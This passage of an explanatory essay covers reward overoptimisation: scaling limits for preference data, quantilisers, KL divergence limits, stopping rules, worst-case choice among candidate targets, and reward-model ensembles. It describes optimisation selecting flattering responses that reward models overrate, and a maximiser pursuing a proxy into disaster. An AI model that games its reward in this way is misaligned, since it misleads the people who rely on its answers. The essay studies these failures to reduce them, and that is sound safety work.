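The 2022 study found no clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one in a model where the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

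gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

*K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, only some of which are relevant, and the best of *n* draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean.

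This means that extra preference data helps surprisingly little. If *p* is 1%, 600 comparisons can support a gain of at most about 2.3 standard deviations, and 500 times as many (300,000) raise that limit only to 4.2. The formula also suggests allowing a divergence of about 2.6 nats in the first case and 8.7 in the second. Allowing less wastes data, and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log *M* explained 99.0% and *M* itself explained 57.1%. These results clearly show diminishing returns, but the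 first two fits were too close to tell apart. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root of log *M* fitted better.

Developers may therefore be able to estimate in advance how much optimisation their data can support, although Maier and colleagues doubt this. The estimate relies on well-behaved rewards, and a narrow spike like the one in the railway example could make it wrong. The experiments also use a gold model with a single set of preferences, so they leave out the effects of fatigue and flattery on human raters and the distortion that comes from pooling people who disagree.

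### Quantilisers and divergence limits

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to a system that always picks the option with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top share *q*, and picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% does so at most one time in 10,000, however wrong the proxy is. If a railway has a million equally likely switch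 settings, and the only one that causes a crash scores highest on the proxy, a maximiser always causes the crash, while a quantiliser that keeps the top 10% causes it one time in 100,000.

But brilliant actions can't become much more likely either. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a system that takes a single sample from the actions of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If one in a billion actions sampled from the base distribution is a solution, sampling from the top 1% finds one at most one time in ten million. Sampling from a smaller share makes the system more capable but weakens the guarantee.

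The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. A system that keeps the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was without that selection. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

A simple approximation is to draw *N* responses from a base model and return the one with the highest proxy score, as Aouad and colleagues did in their experiments. A response must be drawn at least once to be returned, so its probability is at most *N* times what it was under the base model.

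A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a quantiliser does, because it restricts the average change in log probability instead of the largest change. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a million and the limit is 2 nats. A policy within this limit can cause the disaster about 18% of the time, and will do so if the proxy rates the disaster highly enough. A quantiliser with a divergence of 2 nats keeps the top 13.5% of actions, so it can raise the risk only to about 7.4 in a million.

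Developers nevertheless use divergence penalties because they fit easily into training. The penalties work best if the reference policy already behaves acceptably and the proxy has no enormous errors. They also make it harder to move away from a reference policy that behaves badly.

### Stopping, revising and postponing the choice

Developers can also stop optimising when things get worse, improve the proxy and start again. Neth calls this "chill optimization". They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when harm appears late or has several possible causes.

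Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more systematic method. At each stage, the proxy tracks the features that currently matter most and least to true utility, relative to the resources they require, and the machine holds all other features constant. Under compactness, this leads to the best state. Neth objects that designers would need to know how much every feature matters in every state, and that with this knowledge they would have little need for a proxy.

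Another possibility is to train a system to predict and apply values only when someone uses the prediction. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, identifies conditions under which this is at least as good as building preferences into training, whatever decision the prediction is for. Suppose a hospital considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then treat any patient whose probability of disease is at least

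1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

If the hospital later changes its mind about the ratio, it can change the threshold. Training with the nine-to-one ratio built in could produce a model that never learns to distinguish between some patients, and no new threshold could recover that information. However, using a separate threshold means that users have to apply the rule themselves, and Gans finds that building preferences into training can be better when this is too demanding for them.

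### Planning for the worst candidate

A designer who has several plausible targets can have the machine choose the option whose worst score across them is highest. If the targets are average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person, the worst scores are 1 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the machine picks B. If average welfare is the right target, B scores a third of a point below the best option.

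The method depends on a common scale. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether to count Ben's welfare once or four times. The totals for A, B and C are 13, 15 and 16 if Ben counts once, and 31, 30 and 28 if he counts four times. Every option's total is lowest when Ben counts once, so the machine picks C and ignores the possibility that he should count four times.

The designer could compare losses instead. C loses 3 points if Ben should count four times, and A loses 3 if he should count once, while B never loses more than 1. The machine therefore picks B. But multiplying all the totals by ten in the case where Ben counts four times raises B's loss to 10 and makes A the cautious choice, even though it doesn't change how either candidate ranks the options.

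Developers do something similar when they train several reward models and trust a response only if all of them score it highly. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this can reduce overoptimisation. The method works best when the models make different mistakes. If every model scores flattery highly, requiring them to agree doesn't filter it out, and Neth makes the same point about features that no proxy in a set can measure. Adding more candidates makes a shared mistake less likely, but one very pessimistic candidate can rule out everything except inaction, much as a poor world model can leave a "safe" policy unable to act.

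### Which errors each target invites

Omissions are the main danger for welfare targets, because designers leave out what they can't measure and people they don't count. A machine that protects the worst-off person but leaves out Cleo picks A, which gives the worst-off person a welfare of 1 instead of 5, the largest loss possible in the example. Neth gives the case of governments that use GDP as a proxy for welfare.

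Ordinary measurement error is less dangerous for some welfare targets than for others. If a survey measures everyone's welfare to within half a point under every option, the average and the worst-off person's welfare are also right to within half a point, so the machine's choice scores at most 1 point below the best option. The product rule is more sensitive to error when somebody's welfare is close to zero. If two people have welfare of 0 and 1, their geometric mean is 0, but overstating each by 0.1 raises it to 0.33.

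Optimising a preference target tends to select for its errors. A reward model overrates responses that seem better than they are, such as flattering ones, and training favours those responses because they score highly. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if most annotators also overrate them. Developers often judge reward models by how well they predict people's choices, but this measures average accuracy, which doesn't bound the loss.

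Preference targets have an advantage because a language model's ordinary responses provide a mostly harmless reference policy. An AI planner that maximises a country's welfare may have no such baseline for public policies no society has tried.

Averaging over many candidate utility functions gives a value learner some protection against a single bad one, but only if their scores are bounded. Suppose the learner gives 99% of its credence to functions that score some action at −5 and 1% to a function that scores it at 1,000. The average is about +5, so the learner ranks the action above doing nothing, which every function scores at 0. If all scores had to be between −5 and 5, the average could be no higher than −4.9.

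Marklund and colleagues' theorem about information applies to objectives that designers fix in advance. They suggest that continual feedback from people could reduce the burden. A value learner is built to use such feedback, though a misspecified prior can still lead it to dismiss a correction.
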